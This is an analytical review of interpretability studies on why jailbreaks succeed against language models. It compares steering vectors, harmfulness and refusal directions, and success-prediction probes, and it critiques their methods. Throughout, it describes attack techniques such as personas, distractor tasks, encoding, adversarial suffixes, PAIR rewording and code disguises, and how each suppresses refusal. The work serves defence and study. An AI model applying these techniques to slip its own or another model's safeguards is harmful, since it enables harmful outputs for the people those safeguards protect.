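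The size of the fall did not track success. Distractor tasks and poems, which hide the request among writing exercises, produced the largest falls, yet the poems wrapper succeeded on only about a third of requests on Vicuna 13B and Qwen. A persona that casts the model as an amoral confidant lowered harmfulness comparatively little on Qwen, although Ball and colleagues put its success rate there at 96.88%. (Their table of success rates has 96.02%, a difference of three requests.)

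Ball and colleagues measured the fall in harmfulness only on jailbreaks that succeeded. If the fall were just as large when jailbreaks fail, it couldn't be what makes them succeed. The 2024 version did include ineffective types, and most of them lowered harmfulness less. The two exceptions were removing the vowels from a request and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. Both gave activations a negative cosine with the harmfulness direction, compared with 0.55 for plain requests, yet they succeeded on only 18% and 19% of requests. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes didn't understand the altered text, in which case a low harmfulness reading would reflect confusion.

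A comparison within one technique gives a different result when it includes failed attempts. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tried them on requests that GCG had not optimised them for. That gave 990,000 combinations per model, most of which failed on the more resistant models. They measured how far each suffix moved a request's activation away from the refusal direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shift multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model.

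Differences between the two studies could explain why the size of the push matters in only one of them. The suffixes are similar in style, so little besides the push varies between them, whereas a poem and a persona differ in many ways that affect both the activation and the answer. The suffix study also used a direction derived from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and chosen for its effect on refusal, while the other study derived its direction from matched rewrites. The suffix result is still a correlation. As with the single suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested, a large push may be a sign that the model is about to comply rather than the cause.

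To test how much the steering depends on harmfulness, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed each jailbreak vector's component along the harmfulness direction and steered with the remainder (middle column of the table above). On both Vicuna models and Qwen, the vectors became much less effective at restoring refusal, although they still did better than the random vector. The cosines between them hardly changed. Most of their similarity therefore comes from something other than the harmfulness component, even though much of their effect depends on it. This would be expected if a good part of the similarity came from the baseline, length or style.

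Results differed widely between jailbreak types, which the averages don't show. On Vicuna 13B, the remainder of the vector from a wrapper that restricts punctuation and vocabulary left only 10% of jailbreaks working. The remainder from a wrapper that supplies examples of harmful answers left 71% working, slightly more than the random vector did. If all jailbreaks worked by suppressing harmfulness, removing the harmfulness component should have weakened their vectors to a similar degree.

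MPT is an exception, since removing harmfulness made almost no difference there. This may be because its harmfulness direction is poor. Ball and colleagues validated the directions by adding them to plain harmless questions, and in their examples the other three models refused. MPT's answer began with a disclaimer that it couldn't take sides on social change, then listed ways to campaign for it.

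Other evidence counts against a single mechanism. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately on the prompt tokens and found a different pattern for each of three attacks. A persona attack lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. An automated attack that keeps rewording the request lowered harmfulness but activated refusal. An attack that disguises the request as code lowered both. Kumar and Ahuja add that one technique may work through different changes on different kinds of request, such as violence and cyberattacks. A vector averaged over 282 requests would hide that variation, so they patch one jailbreak at a time. Since the plain and wrapped prompts differ in length, they repeat or skip activations from the plain request to align the two sequences.

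### Wrappers with the working part removed

The dataset contains better controls than the Italian vector. Ball and colleagues ran the variants in which Wei and colleagues had removed or reversed the part of a wrapper they thought made it work. The dataset also includes a wrapper that asks for an encyclopedia article, with and without a closing cue for the title. Each cell gives the percentage success rate of the full wrapper, then of the variant.

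| Full wrapper / variant | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against refusing / rules inverted | 83.5 / 4.8 | 72.7 / 2.3 | 48.0 / 1.4 | 32.4 / 0.9 |
| Agreeable opening / neutral greeting | 66.5 / 8.0 | 85.5 / 33.0 | 66.2 / 9.4 | 86.1 / 24.4 |
| Distractor tasks / one task, withdrawn | 79.3 / 6.8 | 79.3 / 34.9 | 64.2 / 24.2 | 78.1 / 33.0 |
| Article with title cue / without cue | 67.3 / 10.2 | 56.5 / 26.7 | 43.2 / 6.0 | 77.0 / 59.4 |

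The published version reports these success rates but builds no vectors from the inverted rules, the neutral greeting or the withdrawn task. It does build a vector from the article wrapper without its cue, but only on MPT, where that wrapper succeeds more than half the time.

Vectors from the failed variants would test the claim of a shared mechanism. The inverted rules are about as long as the originals, have the same layout and use many of the same words, and their vector would be computed by subtracting the same baseline. If that vector were as similar to a persona's vector as the working rules' vector is, the cosines would be weak evidence about why jailbreaks succeed. If subtracting it also stopped persona jailbreaks, the steering results could be explained without a shared mechanism too. If neither happened, the claim of a shared mechanism would be much more convincing.

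The variants would also allow researchers to remove the baseline altogether. Subtracting the vector for the inverted rules from the vector for the working rules gives

(a_rules − b) − (a_inverted − b) = a_rules − a_inverted

The same subtraction for the agreeable opening and the neutral greeting gives a second vector. Neither vector contains b, and the two have no wrapper in common, so a shared baseline could no longer make them similar. Length and formatting would also contribute much less to their similarity. A clearly positive cosine between them would be better evidence than any of the published cosines that the two techniques have something in common.

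The similarity between jailbreaks could still reflect a common result instead of a common mechanism. The model usually answers with the working version of a wrapper and refuses with its variant, and Ball and colleagues read activations just before the answer begins. Two jailbreaks that defeat refusal in unrelated ways might look alike at that point because the model is about to comply. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only requests that the model refuses under both versions and checking whether the working wrapper still shifts the activations in a common direction. On Vicuna 13B, though, the jailbreak that gives the model rules against refusing failed on just 58 of the 352 requests, so few would remain, and those may be the ones the model refuses most firmly.

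## Every request crossed with every technique

A jailbreak vector averages over all the requests that use the same wrapper, so it can't show why the wrapper works on one request and fails on another. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for that difference in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by putting the same 300 harmful requests through 35 attack methods. They recorded which attempts succeeded and trained probes to predict success from a model's activations before it answers. The probes did fairly well on techniques included in their training but poorly on a new one.

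Kirch and colleagues conclude that different kinds of jailbreak exploit different features of a prompt. Ball and colleagues had found that the vector from one jailbreak technique stops most others, and took this as a sign of a shared mechanism. Whether the two results conflict depends on what the probes learned.

### What the grid holds fixed

Kirch and colleagues, who first released their work in 2024, describe the dataset as 10,800 jailbreak attempts. This total includes 10,500 prompts made by applying 35 methods to 300 requests, plus the 300 plain requests, which an appendix counts as a 36th form. The grid seems to have gaps, since the charts of success rates list 34 forms for Gemma 7B and 32 for the other four models. GCG and AutoDAN, both attacks written by search programs, appear only in Gemma's chart.

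Crossing requests with techniques removes a confound that is easy to miss in jailbreak data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that in one public collection, all the prompts for one suffix attack share the same underlying request. A detector that does well on them may have learned to recognize that request rather than the attack. The paper rebuilds the attack around 850 different requests and also tests those requests without the suffix.

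Results are no easier to interpret when every prompt has its own request. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 attack prompts on Llama-2 7B, each paired with a harmless prompt. A measure of how far the attack rerouted the model's internal computation correlated with success at 0.461. But only four attacks succeeded, and both the technique and the request changed from prompt to prompt. One of the failed prompts contained no specific request, only an instruction to comply with all requests.

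Kirch and colleagues test every technique on the same requests, so one technique can't look stronger because its requests are milder. The plain requests also provide a baseline. On Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 31 wrappers in the chart rank above the plain request, and the highest is the neutral greeting that Wei and colleagues used as a control. (A summary table lists the agreeable opening as the highest instead, but the chart places it in the lower half.) Many of the successes on this model may therefore be requests it would have answered anyway.

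Kirch and colleagues graded answers with a classifier from HarmBench, which counts an answer as a success if it carries out the request, even with warnings attached. Refusals and vague or incoherent answers count as failures. Base64 requests were among the least successful on all five models, probably in part because small models read Base64 badly. The probes were therefore predicting a mixture of the models' willingness and ability to carry out requests. A second automated grader ranked the techniques similarly by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but this doesn't show how often the graders agreed on individual answers, which the probes learn from.

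### Accuracy on known and left-out techniques

The main probes read the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all the model's layers. One probe was linear. The other two, a small transformer and a neural network with one small hidden layer, can use combinations of features that a linear probe misses. For each model, Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes, then split the attempts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with every technique included.

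In a second test, they took the ten most successful techniques on each model, left one out of training at a time, and tested the probe on the omitted technique. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show averages over the omitted techniques.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Known techniques, linear | Known techniques, neural network | Left-out technique, linear | Left-out technique, neural network |
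|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6 | 77 | 75 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 87 | 86 | 62 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8 | 83 | 81 | 64 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9 | 89 | 87 | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 81 | 81 | 41 | 51 |

The transformer probes followed the same pattern, scoring 70% to 88% on known techniques and 48% to 76% on left-out ones. Ministral was the exception among the five models, and Kirch and colleagues note that it lacks explicit safety fine-tuning.

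Individual results often fell below 50%, the score for guessing on balanced data. But the linear probe on Llama 3.1, which averaged 62%, exceeded 80% on more than a third of the left-out sets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for probes for harmful intent, each trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across the left-out datasets, compared with about one point when the training data included examples from every dataset.

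### Recognising the technique instead of the outcome

Suppose technique A succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and technique B succeeds on 10 of the same 100. The data are already balanced, with 100 successes and 100 failures. A probe that detects only which technique was used, and predicts success for A and failure for B, is right on 180 of the 200 attempts (90%) without learning anything about why A failed on ten requests or why B succeeded on ten.

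Balancing within each technique removes this shortcut. The researcher keeps A's ten failures and ten of its successes, along with B's ten successes and ten of its failures. Each technique now succeeds half the time, so the same probe scores 50%. But this balancing discards 160 of the 200 attempts.

A researcher can avoid the waste by keeping every attempt and calculating the probe's AUROC separately within each technique. A probe that detects only the wrapper gives all of a technique's attempts the same score, so its AUROC within that technique is 0.5.

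Kirch and colleagues don't say that they balanced successes and failures within each technique, and balancing the dataset as a whole can make the technique a stronger predictor of success. On Llama 3.1, 8% of attempts succeeded, so a balanced set keeps all the successes and only about one failure in 12. The best technique worked on about 40% of requests, or 120 out of 300. If failures were dropped at random, about 16 of its 180 failures would remain, and successes would make up 88% of its balanced data. For a technique with the median success rate of 4%, they would make up about a third. A probe could then be fairly accurate just by recognising techniques. The study lacks a baseline showing the accuracy of a classifier given only the technique's name.

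A probe could also take a shortcut by learning which requests are easy, because the random split allowed the same request to appear in training under one technique and in testing under another. The test set for Llama 3.2 has 197 attempts, which implies about 985 in the whole balanced set, or roughly three for each request. Keeping all forms of a request on the same side of the split would prevent this shortcut, and doing so is simple with a crossed dataset.

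Neither shortcut can show how techniques and requests interact. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tried three templates for an attack that refines its prompt over several rounds. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the best template had succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three had succeeded on 88%. If requests differed only in how easy they were, the best template would have worked wherever a weaker one did, and the two figures would be the same. Some of the gain may come from having three tries. The rest would mean that certain templates work better on certain requests, and a probe that explains jailbreak success ought to predict which template works on which request.

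Probes can perform well even when their training data rules out a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection on six models. The median AUROC was 0.99 in the standard evaluation but dropped to 0.87 when the probes had to tell each attack from a clean twin of the same conversation. Probes trained with matched clean examples reached 0.98 on that harder test, so the activations contained the relevant signal. Retraining Kirch and colleagues' probes on data balanced within techniques would test whether the same holds for jailbreak success.

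### What a failure to transfer can show

A probe that relies on recognising techniques has no learned success rate to apply to a new one. Suppose the probe from the earlier example is tested on technique C, which succeeds on 30% of requests. The probe will predict success every time if C's wrapper resembles A's, for 30% accuracy, or failure every time if it resembles B's, for 70% accuracy. Neither score depends on how C works. The poor results on left-out techniques could therefore mean that the probes never learned a mechanism, rather than that each technique has its own.

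Crossing rules out unfamiliar topics as an explanation for the drop, because the left-out technique uses the same 300 requests as the others.

The 50% baseline is also doubtful. The chart gives 300 attempts for nearly every left-out set, which suggests that Kirch and colleagues tested on all of a technique's attempts without balancing them. No technique succeeded on more than 14% of requests on Llama 3.2, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time. The linear probe's 64% is above 50% but well below 86%. Always predicting success would score 14% or less. A probe trained on balanced data tends to predict success too often when successes are rare, which could push its accuracy below 50% even if it generally ranked successful attempts above failed ones. An AUROC for each left-out technique would show whether the probe ranked attempts better than chance.

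The probe may simply have learned to tell readable prompts from unreadable ones, which could also explain Ministral's better results. The 11 least successful forms on that model all encode, translate or garble the request. Such a probe would predict success for a new readable technique, and it would often be right because the left-out techniques were the ten most successful ones. The probe also had far more successes to learn from on Ministral.

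Other attack probes transfer well, but on an easier task. *BASIS* (2026) distinguishes detecting that a prompt contains an injection from predicting that the injection will succeed. Its detection probes on Qwen3-8B were each trained on one attack type and ranked prompts perfectly on the other five. Attacks can share a recognisable feature, such as text that tries to override earlier instructions, without succeeding for the same reason.

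Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect. They use "universal" to mean features simple enough for current probes to find.

### Predicting success and changing behaviour

Ball and colleagues tested whether a vector from one technique changes what happens under another, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on some techniques predicts what happens under another. A two-coordinate example shows that both results can hold at once.

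Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 4. Plain harmful requests are at (4, 4), so the model refuses them. Technique A lowers the first coordinate to somewhere between −2 and 2, depending on the request, and leaves the second at 4. The technique succeeds when the first coordinate is 0 or lower. Technique B does the same to the second coordinate and leaves the first at 4.

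A probe trained on A relies on the first coordinate. That coordinate is always 4 on B's prompts, so the probe predicts failure every time, even when the jailbreak succeeds. If A's prompts average (0, 4), A's jailbreak vector is (0, 4) − (4, 4) = (−4, 0). Subtracting it from one of B's prompts raises the first coordinate to 8. The two coordinates then sum to between 6 and 10, so the model refuses. A's vector therefore stops every jailbreak that uses B, even though the two techniques lower different coordinates. They share only the final step, where both coordinates count towards refusal.

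Steering that works across techniques is therefore good evidence that jailbreaks share a point of control, but weaker evidence that they reach it by the same mechanism. Poor prediction by a probe across techniques also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Two techniques might lower the same coordinate while the length or formatting of their wrappers shifts the probe's score by different amounts, so a cutoff learned on one would fail on the other.

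The best direction for prediction may also be a poor one for steering for a statistical reason. Suppose one coordinate contains a signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal probe uses both. Pushing activations along the probe's direction would therefore change the second coordinate, even though it has nothing to do with the signal. The difference of means between the two classes lies entirely along the first coordinate.

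Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap between detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They built a series of directions, ranging from one designed to separate the two classes to the plain difference of means, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection. They didn't study jailbreaks, but Kwon found a comparable gap for refusal in small Qwen models, where a probe could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse but no single direction could steer that decision.

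Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer models, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. The non-linear probes were generally more effective than the linear ones, which they take as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. However, they steered with the linear probe's weights, whereas Ball and colleagues used differences of means, and that choice could explain some of the linear probes' weakness. The steering test also used plain requests, so it shows that the features affect compliance in general, not that any particular jailbreak works through them.

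A crossed dataset would allow a better test of a shared mechanism. Within one technique, a researcher could subtract the average activation of failed attempts from that of successful ones. Both averages contain the same wrapper, so its text largely cancels, and the plain requests that all of Ball and colleagues' vectors subtract don't enter the calculation. The successful requests may still be milder than the failed ones. The grid includes the plain form of each, so the researcher can measure that difference and remove it:

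(wrapped successes − wrapped failures) − (the same successful requests, plain − the same failed requests, plain)

The evidence for a shared mechanism would be much stronger than in either study if steering with this vector changed the outcome under a different technique and steering with a vector made from shuffled success labels did not.

### Varying the goal and the framing

Kirch and colleagues could apply every technique to every request because their techniques are mostly fixed text or mechanical changes such as encoding. But many jailbreaks put the request inside a story written specifically for it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats such a prompt as a goal, which is what the user wants, combined with a framing, which is the scenario or justification around it.

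The researchers started with jailbreaks from PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising a prompt based on another model's answers, and with harmless requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 then wrote up to ten versions of each prompt with the same goal and a new framing, and up to ten with the same framing and a new goal. For example, one harmless goal, protecting creative work from piracy, appears both as research for a film script and as a forum post in a documentary drama. This produced 5,286 prompts, and adding goals with no framing brought the total to 6,269. The researchers formed 86,824 pairs with the same goal but different framings, and 89,419 with the same framing but different goals.

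The comparison is less controlled than a full grid. Each goal appears in only some of the framings, and GPT-4.1 had to rewrite much of a scenario to fit a new goal into it, which changed other details.

Farzam and colleagues used the pairs to train a small network that converts a model's activation into two vectors, one for goal and one for framing. Training moves the goal vectors of two prompts closer if the prompts share a goal and farther apart if they don't. It treats framing vectors the same way. Training also penalises overlap between the two vectors and requires that the original activation can be reconstructed from both together. To check the separation, Farzam and colleagues calculated η², the share of a vector's variation that is associated with differences in goal or in framing.

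| Model | Goal vector: explained by goal | Goal vector: explained by framing | Framing vector: explained by framing | Framing vector: explained by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Each vector is more strongly associated with its own factor than with the other, though only barely so for the framing vector on Llama-3. The raw figures are hard to judge because η² rises with the number of groups, even when the groups are meaningless. If the 983 prompts without a framing represent 983 different goals, and the scores cover the whole dataset, assigning prompts to goals at random would give an η² of about 982/6,268, or 0.16. Most of the apparent leakage of goal into the framing vector could then be due to chance. The framing vector's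 η² for framing needs a similar correction, which depends on the number of framings.

Farzam and colleagues then built a jailbreak detector that uses only the framing vector. It learns what this vector looks like for about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose vector differs too much from theirs. With the layer chosen separately for each model, the detector was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations.

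That accuracy is hard to reconcile with a clean separation of goal and framing. The dataset puts harmless goals into the same kinds of fictional scenario as harmful ones. If every framing appeared equally often with harmful and harmless goals, and the framing vector contained nothing about the goal, the detector could do no better than chance. Framing must therefore still correlate with harm in the prompts, or the vector must still contain information about the goal. Farzam and colleagues accept that some overlap is unavoidable, because many goals and framings make no sense together, and they deliberately keep some because it may help detection.

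The detector also differs from Kirch and colleagues' probes in that it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether or not a model would comply with them. To test whether framing makes a jailbreak succeed, researchers would need to record each model's response to the same goal in several framings, then check whether the framing vector predicts which versions the model answers.

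## Separating the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse

The usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts can't separate what a model represents about harm from what it represents about refusing, because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. This is a problem for explaining jailbreaks, because a jailbreak could work either by hiding the harm in a request, so that the model has no reason to refuse, or by leaving the harm visible and blocking the refusal.

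Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks change a model's judgement of harm or just its decision to refuse. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) concluded that jailbreaks work mainly by making the model represent harmful requests as safe. Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused, and concluded that some jailbreaks block refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

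### Four groups instead of two

Let a letter stand for the average activation of each group:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | B |
| Harmless | C | D |

The usual contrast is A − D. With all four groups, a researcher can measure the effect of harm with the model's response held fixed, and the effect of refusal with harm held fixed:

harm = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2

refusal = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2

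These add up to A − D, the usual contrast, so a researcher who has only A and D can't tell how much each of the two effects contributes.

The extra groups introduce new confounds. Harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, so the difference between them (A − B) may partly reflect severity. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, so the difference between them and the harmless requests it answers (C − D) may partly reflect vocabulary.

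### Two tokens, two ways of clustering

Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, using plain requests only. They took refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones as reference clusters and asked which cluster the exceptions fell nearer to. For an exception with activation x, one of their scores was

s = cos(x, A) − cos(x, D)

which is positive when x is closer to the refused harmful requests. They read activations at the last token of the instruction and again at the last template token. The exceptions tended to change sides between the two:

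| | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Nearer refused harmful | Nearer answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer answered harmless | Nearer refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, regardless of the model's response. At the template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless requests it refused grouped by harm on every model.

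They point out another explanation for the template-token result. The model may have misjudged the exceptions, answering harmful requests it judged harmless and refusing harmless ones it judged harmful. The template token could then still represent the model's judgement of harm.

The answered and refused harmful requests might also cluster together at the last instruction token because of shared phrasing, if they came from the same benchmarks. This is a particular concern at that token because its activation depends heavily on which token it is, and harmful and harmless datasets can differ in how their prompts end. The template token, by contrast, is the same in every prompt. Giving all the instructions the same ending would show how much of the clustering by harm remains.

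### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. They computed the refusal direction at the template token. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

A low cosine similarity doesn't establish that the directions represent different concepts. A model may represent the same concept differently at different tokens, and other researchers have found two nearly perpendicular directions that both separate harmful from harmless prompts. Steering on ordinary requests doesn't establish a difference either, because adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them.

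Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing require different words. They described what a user wanted, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the pattern they report, using their examples of a cake and a bomb. They added the refusal direction to both requests, but added the harmfulness direction only to the harmless one and subtracted it from the harmful one.

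| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No (added) |

The harmfulness direction produces refusals on ordinary requests but "Certainly" on this task, so it can't just be making refusal words more likely. This is the most persuasive evidence Zhao and colleagues offer that the direction has something to do with harm.

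Adding the refusal direction makes the model answer "No" whether the request is for a cake or a bomb. If the direction represented harm, adding it to the bomb request should have left the answer at "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues infer that it triggers refusal words without changing the model's judgement of harm. That is plausible, but the model's stated judgement of the bomb request did change, and the test can't show whether an unstated judgement stayed the same. "No" also answers the question directly, whereas a refusing model would decline to answer.

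Replacing "Certainly" and "No" with arbitrary letters, and swapping the letters' meanings on half the trials, would make the test stricter. A direction that only makes negative words more likely should then have little effect, while one that represents harm should still reverse the answer.

### Harm readings under three kinds of jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, prompt templates or persuasion, in which the prompt argues for compliance. They scored each prompt for harm at the instruction token and for refusal at the template token. Refusal scores were generally negative, meaning that the prompts resembled requests the model answers, but harm scores stayed high for some jailbreaks.

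Zhao and colleagues turned the harm clusters into a classifier, Latent Guard, and tested it on jailbreaks that had worked. The results are clearest for persuasion prompts. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. So in about three-quarters of these jailbreaks the activation stayed on the harmful side even though the model complied, and in the rest it crossed to the harmless side.

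In their July 2025 abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce refusal without "reversing" the model's belief that a request is harmful. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they wrote "suppressing" instead, which is a stronger claim. A harm score that falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, has been suppressed but not reversed. The Latent Guard result shows only that most scores didn't reverse, so it is compatible with the fall in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues found when they compared requests with and without jailbreaks.

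Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm readings barely changed. This supports the idea that refusal can change separately from the judgement of harm. But the readings would also have barely changed if they partly reflected the prompts' phrasing, which stayed the same.

### Three attacks that leave different traces

*HARC*, from July 2026, applied the same two-token method to jailbreaks that had succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. It computed both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary dialogues. Because both directions use this usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, their computation differs only in the choice of token.

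The cosine between the harm and refusal directions varied greatly by layer. It peaked around layer 12 and was lowest from about layer 20 to 28. The main measurements come from layer 27 of 32, where the directions were close to perpendicular. Arditi and colleagues selected their refusal direction for Llama-3 8B, a closely related model, at layer 12. The layer that gives the best steering vector may therefore be one where harm and refusal are especially hard to tell apart.

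Each attack left a different trace at layer 27:

| Attack | What it does | Harm, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Assigns a persona | Stays active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Rewords the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

DAN fits the claim that a jailbreak can block refusal while the model still recognises the harm, and CodeAttack fits the claim that one can keep the model from recognising it. PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied. Either the measurement at layer 27 doesn't capture the decision to refuse, or that decision also depends on something else, perhaps the model's judgement of harm.

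PAIR's harm reading also looks suspicious because it was lower than the reading for harmless prompts, which would be strange if the direction measured only harm. *HARC* suggests that the rewording makes the requests resemble safe or educational content. But the reading was negative in nearly every layer, and layers 0 to 4 had some of the lowest values, before much information from the rest of the prompt can have reached the last token. Part of the difference may reflect how the prompts end, because AdvBench requests usually lack a final full stop, while PAIR often produces complete sentences.

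The pattern was less clear on Qwen2.5-7B. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. The evidence that one attack suppresses the refusal reading and another suppresses the harm reading therefore comes mainly from Llama.

*HARC* tested its explanation indirectly by fine-tuning Llama to activate the two directions together on harmful requests. A judge then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1, using 100 requests per attack. PAIR's score fell from 0.47 to 0.06, while CodeAttack's fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. This difference would be expected if CodeAttack activates neither direction, leaving the training little to strengthen. However, ordinary training on refusals lowered PAIR's score further, to 0.047, although the model then refused 24% of the safe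 prompts in XSTest. A fall in PAIR's score is therefore weak evidence about how PAIR works.

### Signals that return during the answer

The two strong readings in DAN and PAIR responses suggest that the model registers harm while writing an answer, even if it didn't at the end of the prompt. *HARC* built separate directions for this stage by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of a response. It generated harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction, then computed

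response harm = harmful answers − harmless answers

response refusal = refusals − harmful answers

and scaled each to length 1. The second comparison is an improvement on the usual one, because both of its groups respond to harmful requests.

The labels "harm" and "refusal" are still questionable for these directions. Successful jailbreaks scored high on the refusal direction, even though it was constructed so that ordinary compliance with a harmful request should score low. *HARC* interprets this as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. It also took each reading at the token where readings for that type of prompt peaked, which favours high values.

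The cosine between the two response directions is another reason for caution. At layer 27, it was 0.27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Both directions use the same average for harmful answers, so a positive cosine means that refusals score higher on "response harm" than harmful answers do. The "response harm" direction evidently measures more than how harmful the model's own words are. It may partly reflect a harmful request or a sensitive topic.

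It is also unclear whether the harm signal from the prompt "returns" during the response. On Qwen, the prompt and response directions for harm had a cosine of 0.31 at layer 27, so less than 10% of each direction's squared length lies along the other. The two directions were better aligned on Llama. Comparing harmful answers with harmless answers on the same topics would show more clearly what the model represents as it writes.

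Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* takes a related approach on Llama-3.2-1B, comparing refusals with harmful answers over the first eight response tokens. The wording of the two already differs by then, so separation between them is weak evidence of how the model decided whether to refuse.

### Probes that read jailbreaks as safe

He and colleagues studied seven attacks on five models: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and Vicuna 1.5 7B and 13B. To train and test probes, they paired 200 AdvBench requests with harmless rewrites by GPT-4. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. They trained the probes on 70% of these prompts and tested them on the remaining 120. They applied the probes to the last token of each prompt at every layer.

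In roughly the first ten layers, the probes gave most jailbreaks a high probability of being safe. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks share a "core mechanism", deceiving the model's perception of harm. But on Llama-2 7B, probe accuracy approached 99% only from around layer 10. In earlier layers the probes were less reliable even on the plain requests they were trained to classify, and jailbreaks look very different from those requests. A "safe" reading in these layers may mean only that the probe doesn't work on jailbreak prompts. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrappers would help to show whether it does.

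Results are more mixed in the later layers. On Llama-2 7B, three attacks still looked safe through the final layer: DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction; ReNeLLM, which embeds it in a task such as completing a table; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts it inside a coding problem. PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves persona prompts, looked harmful by the final layers. In the version of *JailbreakScope* published at USENIX Security in 2026, He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some successful attacks stay close to the harmful cluster. They also caution that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model relies on the same distinction when it refuses.

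The probes may have been measuring refusal instead of harm. To interpret them, He and colleagues checked which words each probe's direction makes more likely. For two of the three probe types, these included "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the harmful end. The third, a linear probe, gave mostly meaningless fragments. He and colleagues take the clearer results as confirmation that the probes found a concept of safety. But these words begin answers and refusals, and the model would normally refuse every harmful request in the training data.

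If the probes track refusal, their PAIR result agrees with *HARC*, which found the refusal direction active under PAIR. It also agrees with Llama-2's likely next words, since the model's later layers favoured refusal words at the last token of a PAIR prompt. Some jailbreaks in the study also began with a refusal before giving the harmful content. He and colleagues' AutoDAN result is harder to reconcile with *HARC*, where the persona attack suppressed refusal. The attacks and the models both differ, and either difference could explain the mismatch.

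He and colleagues also located the attention heads that contribute most to refusing and to agreeing. They found that the more an attack shifted these heads towards agreement, the safer the probes rated its prompts, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. This may not independently support the idea that jailbreaks hide harm, because they chose the heads for their effect on words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which they had obtained from the probes' own directions. Both measures could therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give.

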